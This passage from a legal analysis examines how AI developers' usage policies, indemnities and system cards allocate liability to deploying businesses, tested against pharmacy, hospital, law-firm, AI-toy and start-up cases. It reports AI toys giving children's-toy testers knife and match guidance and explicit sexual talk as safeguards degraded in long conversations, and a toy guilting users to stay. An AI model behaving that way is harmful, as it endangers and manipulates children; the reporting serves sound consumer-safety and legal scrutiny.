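*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) coded the policies of 30 developers line by line and identified 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, OpenAI's had 46, and the startup Writer's had 14. These totals are a poor measure of strictness, because Klyman assigned a category only where the wording was nearly identical, so a developer with one sweeping ban would score lower than one with many narrow bans. Twenty-six policies expressly prohibited misinformation, but only eight expressly mentioned medical advice. Klyman also found that some developers used their policies to keep out competitors or whole industries.

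The same survey included Llama 2, whose weights Meta published under a licence containing its usage policy. Klyman reports that more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face had adopted that licence. Meta also trained Llama 2 to avoid outputs such as unqualified medical advice, but anyone could remove that behaviour by retraining a downloaded copy.

The table compares what four developers require of a business that wants to offer something like the pharmacy chatbot.

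| Developer | Condition on medical uses | Duty concerning end users |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A qualified person reviews individual advice before the customer receives it | Disclose the use of AI, and warn users to check facts |
| OpenAI | A licensed professional has "appropriate involvement" in tailored advice that requires a licence | Do not imply that the AI holds professional credentials |
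| Google (Gemini API, 2024) | No clinical practice or medical advice | Take responsibility for how recipients use the content |
| SpaceXSI | No high-stakes automated medical decisions, in xAI's terms of October 12 as ConductAtlas excerpts them | Bind end users to terms that protect SpaceXSI |

### Allocating the cost

Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI do not promise that their models' answers are right. Anthropic provides its services "as is" and disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate. SpaceXSI does promise that the service will broadly perform as its technical documentation describes. If it doesn't, SpaceXSI can try to fix the problem or let the customer end the contract with a refund for the unused period. OpenAI gave a similar warranty in its services agreement of May 2025.

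Anthropic caps each side's liability at the fees the deployer paid in the previous 12 months, and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI's 2025 agreement had the same cap, and an automated summary by ConductAtlas also lists it in the version that replaced that agreement in January 2026.

Anthropic's liability cap does not apply to indemnities. Anthropic will defend the deployer against claims that the model or its outputs infringe intellectual property, but its indemnity does not cover an injured customer's claim against the deployer. The deployer must defend Anthropic against claims related to any use that breaks the usage policy or to inputs that the deployer or its users supply.

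Suppose the developer in the pharmacy case had used Anthropic's terms, and the chain paid $50,000 a year for access. The jury again awards $1 million, assigning $400,000 to the developer and $600,000 to the chain. If the chain broke the rule on professional review, it probably has to reimburse the developer's full $400,000. If the chain tries to recover its own $600,000 from the developer by arguing that the model was bad, it can get at most $50,000, and perhaps nothing if the arbitrator treats the loss as indirect. The terms apply the cap and its exception equally to both companies, but when someone is injured, only the deployer's indemnity is likely to matter.

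The indemnity does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own "violations of law", and the chain could argue that this includes negligently designing a model. An arbitrator might read the phrase more narrowly.

If the chain had obeyed the usage policy, Anthropic would have to rely on the clause about inputs. That clause more naturally refers to claims about the input itself, such as a claim over a private medical record that the chain had no right to upload. Read literally, though, it might cover almost any claim, because every chatbot answer responds to an input.

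The rule on professional review is an instruction for safe use, and under the indemnity it also determines who pays. Because the rule is vague, a chain could wrongly think its chatbot gives only general information and not realise that it has agreed to cover the developer's damages.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement required the deployer to indemnify OpenAI for third-party claims related to the deployer's own applications, which would have included the pharmacy chatbot, whether or not the deployer had broken a rule. According to an excerpt published by ConductAtlas, xAI's enterprise terms before October 27, 2026 required customers to cover claims that arose from legal violations in their use of the service.

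Anthropic's terms used to be harsher. Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI, and found that all five disclaimed warranties and most types of damages. Anthropic had the broadest indemnity, which required businesses using its API to cover essentially any claim related to their access, even if they had complied with the terms. The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, also argued that small companies would lack the power to negotiate better terms and might not know how much risk they were taking on. The second concern still seems right for a small pharmacy, but a national chain has lawyers who can assess the risk.

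### Monitoring and suspension

Developers keep powers over deployers that a drug maker does not have over physicians. Anthropic monitors use of its services and may warn a customer that it suspects of breaking the policy, or slow, suspend or end that customer's access. SpaceXSI may block particular inputs or outputs without notice if it reasonably believes that a customer has broken its rules. It normally gives a customer at least two business days to fix a serious breach before suspending it completely. It can skip that step for security risks, illegal activity, repeated serious violations, or imminent harm to its own systems or other customers, but the listed exceptions do not include imminent harm to an end user.

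Until October 2022, OpenAI made businesses wait for its approval before launching an application, according to the changelog published with its policies. The next month it also stopped requiring them to register their applications, and said it would monitor for violations instead. The current policies require OpenAI's approval for platforms that give third parties direct access to its models. They don't require it for applications that only use a model to power their features, so the pharmacy chain could launch its chatbot without approval.

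Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies, so how often they use these powers is mostly unknown. A developer's monitoring matters to the chain's customer when it picks up thousands of medical questions from an account with no sign of a pharmacist. Under *Webb*, a supplier that knows such facts cannot simply assume that its buyer is protecting the public.

### What a system card adds

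A usage policy covers a developer's whole range of models, so a deployer that wants facts about one of them has to look at the system card. Klyman observed in 2024 that model cards, which are similar to system cards, list intended and out-of-scope uses but are not enforceable contracts, and that developers' terms generally do not refer to them. That still seems to be true of Anthropic, whose commercial terms incorporate the usage policy, the data processing terms and the pricing page by name, but not the system card. A deployer that relied on a wrong figure in the card would therefore struggle to sue for breach of contract.

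A system card's usefulness to a deploying business depends on what the developer chose to test. In the card for Claude 3, which Klyman quotes, Anthropic described tests of how often the model refused harmless requests. A pharmacy could use that figure to avoid buying a chatbot that won't discuss aspirin. It would get much less use from OpenAI's disclosures about whether its models can help novices create biological threats. Those matter to researchers, governments and anyone else judging whether the developer should have released the model. A card that concentrates on such risks is mainly for them, and a business choosing software for its website is at best a secondary audience.

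The chain would want to know how often the model answers a question about ibuprofen without asking about blood thinners, which ways of asking make this failure more common, and whether connecting the chatbot to prescription records fixes it. If the developer had never tested the model on drug interactions, disclosing that would also help, because the chain would then know it had to run those tests itself.

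Even a card with all of this would describe the model as the developer tested it. The chain then adds a system prompt, perhaps telling the chatbot to be brief and friendly, and a model told to be brief may ask fewer questions. Fine-tuning can change its behaviour further. Ibuprofen, by contrast, is the same drug whichever shop sells it. So the chain would have to run its own tests anyway, and Anthropic already makes deployers responsible for deciding whether outputs suit their use. Developers could make that testing much easier by publishing their test questions along with the scores.

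### How a drug label differs

FDA rules set the headings for an American prescription drug's label, which covers approved uses, dose, contraindications, warnings, side effects and interactions. A doctor can therefore look for interactions in the same place on every label in the current format. The FDA approves the text together with the drug. After that, the maker generally needs the agency's permission to change the text, but it can strengthen a warning on new evidence while the agency reviews the change.

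Over-the-counter ibuprofen in the United States carries a warning about stomach bleeding that lists taking a blood thinner among the things that raise the risk. That warning is more specific than the AI documents, so the customer with the sore knee could have learned more about the danger from the box than the chain could have from any of the clauses above.

Developers write their own documents and revise them when they like. New terms or policies from SpaceXSI, Anthropic and OpenAI appeared or took effect between October 27 and November 20, 2026. Anthropic can change its commercial terms 30 days after posting the new text. Klyman notes that EU law requires developers to disclose some information to deployers, including the usage policy. But no agency approves the wording in advance, as the FDA does for a drug.

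Anthropic's rule on professional review has changed considerably. An early version required a qualified professional to review "any content" that a business in a high-risk field provided to its consumers, which would have covered the ibuprofen answer much more clearly. In August 2025 Anthropic clarified that its high-risk requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. The current policy applies to anyone who uses a model to make a high-risk recommendation, including an employer screening job applicants, but excludes general information. Each version may be a reasonable compromise, but a chain that designed its chatbot around one of them would have had to keep checking whether the design still complied.

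The published rules may not be the ones that bind a particular deployer. OpenAI can grant individual partners exceptions to some of its restrictions, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for certain government customers. Some of this flexibility is sensible, since a hospital and a retailer need different rules. But someone injured by a chatbot cannot be sure from the developer's website what the developer told the business that ran it.

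## Whether a deploying business can play the physician's part

To borrow the drug makers' rule, an AI developer would have to persuade a court that a deployer does for the end user roughly what a physician does for a patient. Its argument would run:

1. The deployer has expertise in the field where it uses the model.
2. The deployer judges what each end user needs.
3. The deployer owes the end user a duty of its own.
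4. The deployer has adequate information about the model's dangers.
5. The developer has no practical way to warn the end user.
6. The developer reasonably relies on the deployer to protect the end user.

The developer would conclude that a good warning to the deployer is enough. The premise about reasonable reliance comes from *Webb*, the asbestos case, and the other premises follow the reasons judges have given for the drug rule. A drug maker seldom has to prove reliance, but a developer would have to prove it if the court treated the deployer as an ordinary business buyer.

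### Expertise and individual judgement

Many deployers know far more about their field than the developer does. A hospital has specialists in most branches of medicine, and a pharmacy chain has pharmacists. But a physician understands both drugs and patients, whereas a deployer may understand its customers well but know very little about language models.

Some AI mistakes are easier for a clinician to catch than others. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, describe a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether patients could take Paxlovid, a Covid drug, with verapamil, a heart drug. ChatGPT reported no interaction, but an ingredient of Paxlovid slows the breakdown of verapamil, and the combination can make blood pressure fall dangerously. Etkin and Joralemon think any prescriber would recognise the danger. An invented study supporting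 an unusual dose would be harder to catch. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a 2026 paper on misdiagnosis, argues that under realistic working conditions a clinician is less able than the developer to detect a fluent answer backed by fabricated evidence. It calls applying the learned intermediary doctrine to clinical AI a "structural misapplication".

Most deployers would find individual judgement harder to supply than expertise. A physician considers one patient at a time, whereas a business with a chatbot makes its decisions when it designs the product, and the model then answers thousands of strangers. A chatbot with access to prescription records could check a customer's other medicines every time, so the developer might argue that software can pay more attention to the individual than a hurried doctor does. But the judgement would then come from the model, and the developer would be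 relying on the model to catch its own mistakes. In *Davis*, the polio vaccine case, a medical society's decision for a whole community did not count as individual judgement, and most businesses with chatbots are closer to that society than to a family doctor.

### The deployer's duty and what it knows

A deployer that sells to the public generally has to take reasonable care not to injure its customers, so the premise about duty usually holds in some form. It is strongest for professionals. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports that when AI only assists, most legal experts still consider the human professional responsible for the final decision. A physician's duty also goes further than a retailer's, because a physician has to discuss a treatment's risks with the patient, while a retailer doesn't normally have to explain to each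 customer what its chatbot gets wrong.

The premise about information is weaker. Developers' documents contain mostly general warnings, and even a specific one is useless if nobody reads it. In the essay *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor*, Silvertooth (2026), a physician, describes routinely clicking "I agree" on software updates and says most colleagues treat the terms as background noise, though Silvertooth now considers them the most honest risk disclosures in digital health. This is one doctor's impression, much weaker evidence than the prescription records that showed how little the cisapride warning changed prescribing. It doesn't show how often a hospital's lawyers read the terms, or whether anyone redesigns a product because of a system card.

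The document may also go to the wrong person. A drug warning is addressed to the doctor who decides on the treatment. With AI, a hospital's managers may accept the developer's terms, and the doctor who has to catch the AI's mistakes may never see the warning. In Silvertooth's example, a doctor discovers an AI feature that was quietly added to the patient record system.

### Reaching the end user and relying on the deployer

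A developer often doesn't know who its end users are. It can't add a notice to a deployer's product, and if it has published the model's weights, it may have no connection with users at all. But when the model runs on the developer's servers, every answer comes from them, and the developer can train the model to include a warning in the answer when the user needs it, which a drug maker can't do with a pill. However, people soon ignore a warning that appears on every answer, and a deployer may instruct the model to leave it out. The claim that the developer can't reach the end user is more convincing in a hospital, where a doctor reads the answer and the patient never sees it.

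Whether reliance is reasonable depends mostly on what the developer knows about the business. A developer may have good reason to trust a hospital it has spent months negotiating with, but it has much less reason to trust a stranger who signed up online with a credit card.

### A hospital

When a hospital gives its doctors a model that flags drug interactions or suggests doses, Etkin and Joralemon think the doctrine "may still shield" the developer from claims that it failed to warn patients. The physician still exercises independent judgement before any advice reaches the patient. They add that recent FDA guidance on such software assumes the same kind of supervision. Their prediction covers only failure-to-warn claims.

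A case about simpler software shows how a contract might also help the developer. The Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023) arose from the death of 29-year-old Joshua Sampson. After his father died of a congenital heart defect, Sampson went to a family clinic in August 2015 for up to 31 tests that HeartWise had selected. Clinic staff ran the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software marked each result normal or abnormal. The measurements from his heart ultrasound came back as normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him in effect that he had a clean bill of health. He died less than three weeks later, and a private autopsy found a congenital heart condition. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film while Sampson was alive.

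HeartWise's licence gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court upheld judgment for HeartWise on the negligence claim. It reasoned that the clinic was responsible for interpreting scans, diagnosing patients and referring them to specialists, while HeartWise had to enter the data correctly and keep accurate protocols in its software. Sampson's widow had not alleged that HeartWise failed to do either. On appeal she argued that the programme was badly designed, but she had not alleged this in her complaint and her experts had not said it. One expert blamed the clinic for giving a 29-year-old a screening designed for people in their fifties.

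A licence can therefore affect the claim of a patient who never signed it, by showing which tasks the software company had taken on. But the ruling did not rest on the learned intermediary doctrine, and the court never had to decide whether the software was well designed. The court revived the widow's fraud claim against HeartWise because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had relied on the company's public statements about its programme. HeartWise had promised in its brochure to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". An AI developer would run a similar risk if it left all judgement to doctors in its contract but promised patients a diagnosis in its advertising.

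Clinicians have a serious objection to such clauses, which assign them responsibility without the time or information to exercise it. If a model drafts 60 replies to patients a day and a doctor needs four minutes to check each one against the patient's record, the checking takes four hours. A hospital that bought the software to save time is unlikely to schedule those hours. *Beyond Automation* (2026) calls the comparison with drugs useful but says it becomes strained when clinicians cannot independently verify the system, or when proper oversight depends on arrangements they don't control. Etkin and Joralemon also cite scholarship that calls clinicians who use opaque systems "unlearned intermediaries".

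The developer can answer that the hospital decides how much time its doctors get. That is a reasonable argument between the two companies, but it is weaker if the developer sold the product as a way to save that time, because it then had reason to know that careful review was unlikely. The patient could also be left without a claim against either the doctor or the developer. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026), which discusses UK law, argues that a clinician's obligations depend on what a human can reasonably grasp and act on. If a hurried doctor acted reasonably and the developer had met its duty by warning the hospital, the patient would have to show that the hospital itself was at fault.

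The learned intermediary doctrine fits hospitals better than it fits most other deployers. The developer's position is strongest when its warning is specific and the doctors actually review the AI's answers.

### A law firm

A law firm whose lawyers use a model for research and drafting satisfies most of the premises almost as well. The lawyers have professional training, advise one client at a time and owe each client competent work. More than most people, they can also be expected to read a contract. A lawyer can look up a case the model cites before filing the brief, whereas a doctor may not learn for weeks whether a diagnosis was right. The RISE Act, a federal bill, defines a "learned professional" similarly.

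Yet the doctrine would seldom decide the outcome here. A client who loses money because of a bad contract clause has a malpractice claim against the firm. Negligence law gives only limited protection against purely financial loss, so the developer would often win even without the doctrine. The doctrine could matter more if an error led to a client losing their liberty. The analysis also changes if the firm puts a chatbot on its website to answer tenants' questions, because no lawyer reads the answers before the tenants do. The firm is then in much the same position as the pharmacy chain.

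### A toy maker

In November 2025 the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund published *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The researchers bought four AI toys, but one could not stay online long enough for a full test. Two others, Curio's Grok (a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's model) and a small robot called Miko 3, deflected most questions about dangerous objects and adult subjects. The fourth was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose another model.

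On GPT-4o, Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. When they switched it to a Mistral model, it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. In conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour, Kumma on GPT-4o discussed sex explicitly and introduced sexual topics the researchers had not raised. Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions, and that the toys' answers varied between conversations.

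OpenAI did not allow anyone under 13 to use its models. When PIRG asked why toy makers could build on them, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which required deployers to "keep minors safe". It also said it gave deployers tools for detecting harmful content and monitored its services for violations. PIRG could not determine whether toy makers had to use those tools.

OpenAI had made a more useful disclosure three months earlier, in August 2025, when it said publicly that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This is what then happened with Kumma. A developer's lawyer could call the disclosure an adequate warning, but it was a general public statement. A toy maker that read only the usage policy would have learned what it had to prevent but not when the model was most likely to fail.

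OpenAI suspended FoloToy within about a week of PIRG's report. A spokesperson told NPR that the suspension was "for violating our policies" (Michigan Public, 2025). FoloToy stopped selling the bear and later changed it after an internal safety audit (The National, 2025). *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reported that by mid-December the bear was back on sale and no longer explained matches or sexual kinks to PIRG's testers. The terms of OpenAI's suspension remained undisclosed.

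PIRG next examined how AI companies vet the businesses that use their models. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports the results, which PIRG published in March 2026. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built a chatbot imitating an AI teddy bear on three platforms, in under 15 minutes each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three as Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so Anthropic's questions did not stop them.

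FoloToy was still advertising access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1. OpenAI said its suspension of FoloToy remained in force, and Landymore could not establish whether FoloToy's claim was false or the company had found a way around the suspension. Google forbids deployers to use its AI in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys described as running on Gemini. OpenAI responded that its rules apply to every business using its API and that it runs automated classifiers to help protect minors.

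In November 2026 PIRG tested seven chatbot toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma now cuts off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Alilo's plastic bunny, marketed for children as young as 3, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. GoLabs' stuffed panda also gave sexually explicit answers, and gave researchers a ten-point list of places to find knives. The filters on both toys weakened as conversations went on. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys PIRG had flagged. In early December Amazon began removing many more AI toys and introduced its own safety screening, according to *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026).

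A toy maker is a poor substitute for a physician. It may know very little about chatbots, even if it knows a great deal about choking hazards, and it doesn't assess each child as a physician assesses each patient. The AI toy Kumma had no age setting. A toy maker owes children reasonable care, but it may also profit from keeping them talking. Miko 3, another AI toy, told a researcher it would feel "very sad" if the researcher left, and sometimes suggested content that required a paid subscription. A three-year-old can't read a warning, but the toy maker could print one on the box for the parents.

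That leaves the sophisticated intermediary doctrine, under which the developer would have to prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the toy maker. Before November 2025, OpenAI could have made a respectable argument that it did, since it had a written rule and said it monitored for violations. But it suspended FoloToy only after PIRG reported the problem. Since then, every major developer has had reason to know that toy makers can fail badly, and asking new customers whether their product is for children would take very little effort. R.J. Cross, a PIRG researcher, told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who says they are making something for kids.

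Reliance would be more reasonable with a large toy company. OpenAI has partnered with Mattel, which makes Barbie and has long experience with toy safety. A letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) questioned that partnership, given OpenAI's advice that ChatGPT is not for children under 13. Mattel could presumably tell OpenAI how it tests its products. Many toy makers are less open, at least with the public. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* criticizes them for disclosing too little about which models they use, how they test their toys and what guardrails they have.

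### What the deployer can change

FoloToy's repair of Kumma points to a difference from drugs that favours developers. A deployer can rewrite the model's standing instructions, add filters, or train a derivative copy, whereas a physician can choose the dose but can't reformulate the pill. Curio's rocket also appears to have relied partly on OpenAI's technology in 2025, and it refused most of the questions Kumma answered. Murray and colleagues could not tell which models Curio used, so the comparison is imperfect, but FoloToy evidently could have sold a safer bear.

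A developer could fairly ask a jury to put more of the fault on a business with that much control, but that control also weakens the comparison with a physician. A business that redesigns a product and sells it under its own name acts as a manufacturer, and the learned intermediary doctrine concerns what a manufacturer owes when a professional chooses its finished product for a patient. The rules for component parts seem to fit the developer better, because it supplied one part of a toy that somebody else designed.

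A deployer's changes also have limits. OpenAI said its model failed in long conversations because parts of the safety training may degrade, and a toy maker does not repair that training by adding a filter. After PIRG's 2025 tests, Alilo promised a rigorous review, but its bunny failed again a year later. The developer knows more about the underlying weakness and can work on it for every deployer at once.

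### A two-person start-up

Two programmers, neither of them a clinician, build an app that answers questions about medicines. They might know their users well, particularly if one of the programmers has the illness the app is about. But nobody with medical training considers the individual user, and the programmers may not know which of the model's errors are dangerous. If they use Anthropic's models and the app gives individual medical advice, they have agreed to have a qualified person review that advice, but they don't employ one.

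The developer might say that it relied on that promise. Under *Webb* the reliance would have to be reasonable, which is hard to argue if the developer never asked who would do the reviewing. However, the developer may have a vast number of small customers, and if it had to inspect each of their products, it might stop serving them, leaving some patients without information they could not get elsewhere. That supports simpler checks, such as asking every new customer whether it plans to give medical advice and requiring those that do to provide evidence of a reviewer.

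The learned intermediary doctrine doesn't fit the start-up, and the sophisticated intermediary doctrine probably wouldn't protect the developer either. The choice of rule matters especially to an injured user here, because two founders with little money and perhaps no insurance can't pay a large judgment.

### The developer's own chatbot

When a consumer asks ChatGPT or Claude directly about a medicine, the company that trained the model also runs the product, so there is no intermediary to warn. Etkin and Joralemon conclude that the basis for the drug makers' protection then "falls away". They leave open whether negligence, strict product liability or another theory of liability would apply instead. For the duty to warn, the closest comparison in drug law is an over-the-counter medicine, whose maker has to warn the buyer.

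Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults in which 21.5 per cent had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medicines because of what it told them. Unlike the websites patients have long taken advice from, a chatbot tailors its answer to the person asking. Etkin and Joralemon also describe an experiment in which participants could not reliably tell inaccurate AI answers from a physician's and trusted both about equally.

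The patient's own doctor may still become involved. Etkin and Joralemon argue that ordinary malpractice law may come to require doctors to ask patients whether they have used a chatbot for medical advice. Doctors already have to ask what patients are taking, but that question can miss a medicine the patient has only thought about starting, or one the patient stopped on a chatbot's advice. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 29 per cent said no patient had ever told them about using AI.

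This doctor did not choose the chatbot for the patient, has received no warning from the developer about the chatbot's errors, and may first hear of the advice after the patient has followed it. These facts would weaken a developer's argument that the doctor is the missing intermediary.

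## Why a warning does not excuse an unsafe design

Even a perfect warning would defeat only one of the claims an injured customer can bring against a developer. The customer can also argue that the developer should have designed the model differently, and for most products a court will consider that argument however good the warning was. Prescription drugs are the main exception. A developer that wants the same exception has to explain why courts should treat its model like a prescription drug rather than like most other products.

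### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Sharkey recounts that the 1965 Restatement adopted this test when most cases concerned manufacturing defects. As more plaintiffs challenged product designs, most courts turned to some form of risk-utility test, under which the jury weighs a design's benefits against its dangers.

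The 1998 Restatement sets a demanding risk-utility test, under which the plaintiff usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design was available at the time of sale. The article *Restatement Third, Torts* calls this requirement by far the Restatement's most controversial provision, and Sharkey reports that courts have not widely adopted it. California's test is much more favorable to plaintiffs. Under a jury instruction that Ramakrishnan reproduces, the plaintiff has to prove only that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how grave and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and that design's cost and disadvantages.

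The choice of test affects how much a disclaimer helps the developer. If every answer carries a notice that AI makes mistakes, a developer can argue under the consumer expectations test that nobody should have expected the answer to be right. The customer with the sore knee could reply that people on a pharmacy's website expect to be asked what a pharmacist would ask. Under the risk-utility test, the notice should count only as far as it prevents injuries.

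Ramakrishnan also objects that a court applying the consumer expectations test may look at the wrong person's expectations. After the Oklahoma City bombing, a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against a fertiliser maker because the victims could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A developer might similarly argue that its consumer is the pharmacy chain, which had agreed to terms saying that answers may be false.

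### The rubbish truck

Makers of dangerous products liked to quote comment j to section 402A of the 1965 Restatement. Under that comment, a seller who gives a warning may assume that people will read and heed it, and a product that is safe if they do so is not defective. The 1998 Restatement abandoned that position. Under comment l to section 2, a maker that can reasonably design a danger out of its product must do so, and may not rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the danger in place. According to the comment, warnings do not reach some users, and others are inattentive or not motivated enough to follow them.

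A Massachusetts court had reached much the same conclusion twenty years earlier in a case about a rubbish truck. In October 1970 Leslie Uloth, who worked for the town of Amesbury, was filling in for a sick colleague on the truck. The crew rode on a step at the back. A foot above the step was a sill, and the blade that packed the rubbish came down against it like scissors closing. Uloth pulled the lever that started the blade and lit a cigarette. When the engine grew louder, he thought the truck was about to leave and jumped onto the step. He lost his balance, and the blade severed his left foot.

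In *Uloth v. City Tank Corp*, Abrams (1978) upheld the verdict against the machine's makers. They had argued that the machine worked exactly as intended and that the danger was obvious, and had pointed out that the jury cleared them of negligently failing to warn. Abrams wrote that warnings are relevant but "cannot absolve the manufacturer or designer of all responsibility". A jury may find a design negligent if the plaintiff shows an available change that would have reduced the risk without undue cost or interference with the machine's work, and Uloth had offered evidence of several such changes.

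The judge's main reason was that a warning does not prevent injuries from "instinctual reactions, momentary inadvertence, or forgetfulness", which safety devices exist largely to guard against. Some workers also have no real choice, because they must either use the dangerous machine or leave the job.

An AI developer could use two of the makers' other arguments. The first is that the danger is obvious, which is arguably true of chatbots because everybody knows they make mistakes, but Abrams refused to excuse a maker just because its product was obviously bad. The judge also rejected the second argument, that a product is safe if it works as intended. Under that rule, a maker whose safety feature failed could be liable while a maker that never installed one could not, so a developer with an imperfect filter would be worse off than a developer with no filter.

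The town of Amesbury was somewhat like a deployer. It had bought the packing unit, fitted it to its own truck and assigned its own staff to work on it. Uloth had received no warning or instructions about the blade. One maker tried to blame the distributor, but nobody suggested that the distributor had altered the blade. Deployers often do alter how a model behaves, so a developer would have a stronger argument for blaming the deployer.

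Courts still treat failure-to-warn claims and design claims separately. Aframe (2026), a federal appeals judge, dealt with the case of Luis Prieto, who died after a descending steel beam trapped him in a laser-cutting system. Lawyers Weekly's *Products liability* (2026) reports that the court upheld judgment for the manufacturer on the failure-to-warn claim but sent the design claims back for further proceedings.

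### Why drugs are the exception

Comment k to section 402A covers products that nobody can yet make safe for their intended use. Its best-known example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could cause serious harm but was worth giving because rabies leads to a dreadful death. Such a product is not defective if its maker prepares it properly and gives a proper warning. Some courts have applied the comment to every prescription drug, while others decide drug by drug whether the danger was unavoidable.

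Section 6(c) of the 1998 Restatement is even more favourable to drug makers. It treats a prescription drug's design as defective only if the risks are so great, compared with the benefits, that reasonable health professionals who knew about both would not prescribe it to any class of patients. A drug that helps one small group but would badly hurt everyone else is therefore not defective in design, because physicians can prescribe it only to the group it helps. They need an accurate warning to do that, so the maker's liability depends mostly on the warning. Some courts have refused to follow section 6(c), partly because it makes a design claim almost impossible to win.

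*Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013) shows how little a drug maker may be able to change. In December 2004 a doctor prescribed a painkiller for Karen Bartlett's sore shoulder, and her pharmacist dispensed Mutual's generic version, sulindac. A reaction to it destroyed about 60 per cent of her skin. She spent months in a coma, had 12 eye operations and is nearly blind. The trial court dismissed her failure-to-warn claim because her doctor admitted he had not read the label or the insert. But her design claim went to a jury, which awarded her $21 million.

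The US Supreme Court overturned the award. Alito explained in *Mut. Pharm. Co. v. Bartlett* that New Hampshire's courts weigh a product's usefulness, whether the maker could have reduced the danger without seriously affecting the product's effectiveness or cost, and whether the product carried an effective warning. Mutual could not change the drug because federal law required a generic to have the same active ingredient as the original, and because sulindac's composition is so simple that it is, in the words of Justia's *Mut. Pharma. Co. v. Bartlett* (2013), "chemically incapable of being redesigned". Its only other option was to strengthen the warning, which federal law also forbade a generic maker to do on its own. Because state law required something that federal law prohibited, federal law prevailed.

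An AI developer could not rely on the result in *Bartlett*, which depended on federal rules for generic drugs. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2013) called it an open question how the ruling would affect claims over brand-name drugs. A developer might instead borrow the reason drug law gives warnings so much weight, which is that the maker often has no safer version of the molecule to sell.

Even with a fixed molecule, a maker can stop selling the drug. The lower court in *Bartlett* had said that Mutual could comply with both state and federal law that way, and Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, noted evidence that sulindac was riskier than similar painkillers such as aspirin, with no apparent offsetting benefit. Alito rejected the stop-selling argument because it would eliminate nearly every conflict between state and federal law. But in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), which Ramakrishnan cites, the Pennsylvania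 Supreme Court described a drug maker's duty of care as a continuum from a warning, through a stronger warning, to taking the drug off the market.

The case also shows why the customer with the sore knee might prefer a design claim. If nobody at the pharmacy chain read the developer's usage policy, the developer could argue, as with Bartlett's doctor, that a better warning would have changed nothing. That argument would not affect a claim that the model should have been designed to ask about blood thinners.

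### Whether a model is like a molecule

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can change both the model and the warning after release. It can retrain the model or put a filter around it. Ramakrishnan observes that developers routinely update their models, and OpenAI said in its answer to one lawsuit that it tests each model before and after release and updates it based on the results. A drug maker, by contrast, may not make major changes to an approved formula. It can more easily change the label, so drug law focuses on improving the label.

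A model can also behave differently for different people. Sulindac has the same chemistry in every patient, so only the prescriber can match it to the right patients. A chatbot can ask a retail customer about other medicines and answer a hospital pharmacist directly, if it can tell them apart.

This flexibility complicates the rule that a safer design must have been available at the time of sale. With a rented model, the time of sale could be the day the chain signed the contract or the moment the chatbot answered the customer. If the developer learned how to fix the problem between those dates, the fix came too late to count on the first view, but the developer should have used it on the second. The second view makes more sense for a service that the developer runs every day, but the rule was written for goods that leave the factory once.

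Published weights are more like pills already sold, but the developer could have trained the model differently before publishing it. Mutual never had that option with sulindac.

The comparison with drugs is stronger for some capabilities. Ramakrishnan gives the example of training an open-weight model so that bad actors cannot use it to cause a pandemic, which would unavoidably limit its legitimate use in biological research. Vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge as someone trying to make a virus more dangerous, so training may not be able to separate the two uses completely. Here the developer could fairly say, as in comment k, that the danger comes with the benefit.

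But even then, the comparison with prescription drugs supports requiring more than a written warning. Patients can get these drugs only through a physician, so the law restricts access as well as requiring a warning. The nearest equivalent would be for the developer to check who is asking before unlocking the capability. If no effective safeguard exists and the developer gives the model to someone plainly unfit to have it, Ramakrishnan thinks a design claim would probably fail, because there was no better design. The developer could still be liable in negligence for providing it.

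Section 6(c) would be a particularly bad rule to borrow. A general-purpose model is useful to somebody, so a reasonable professional would nearly always recommend it for some class of users. Under this rule, a model that was excellent at tax law and terrible at drug interactions would have no design defect. That result is tolerable for drugs because a physician keeps them away from the wrong patients, but nobody screens the users of a chatbot on a public website.

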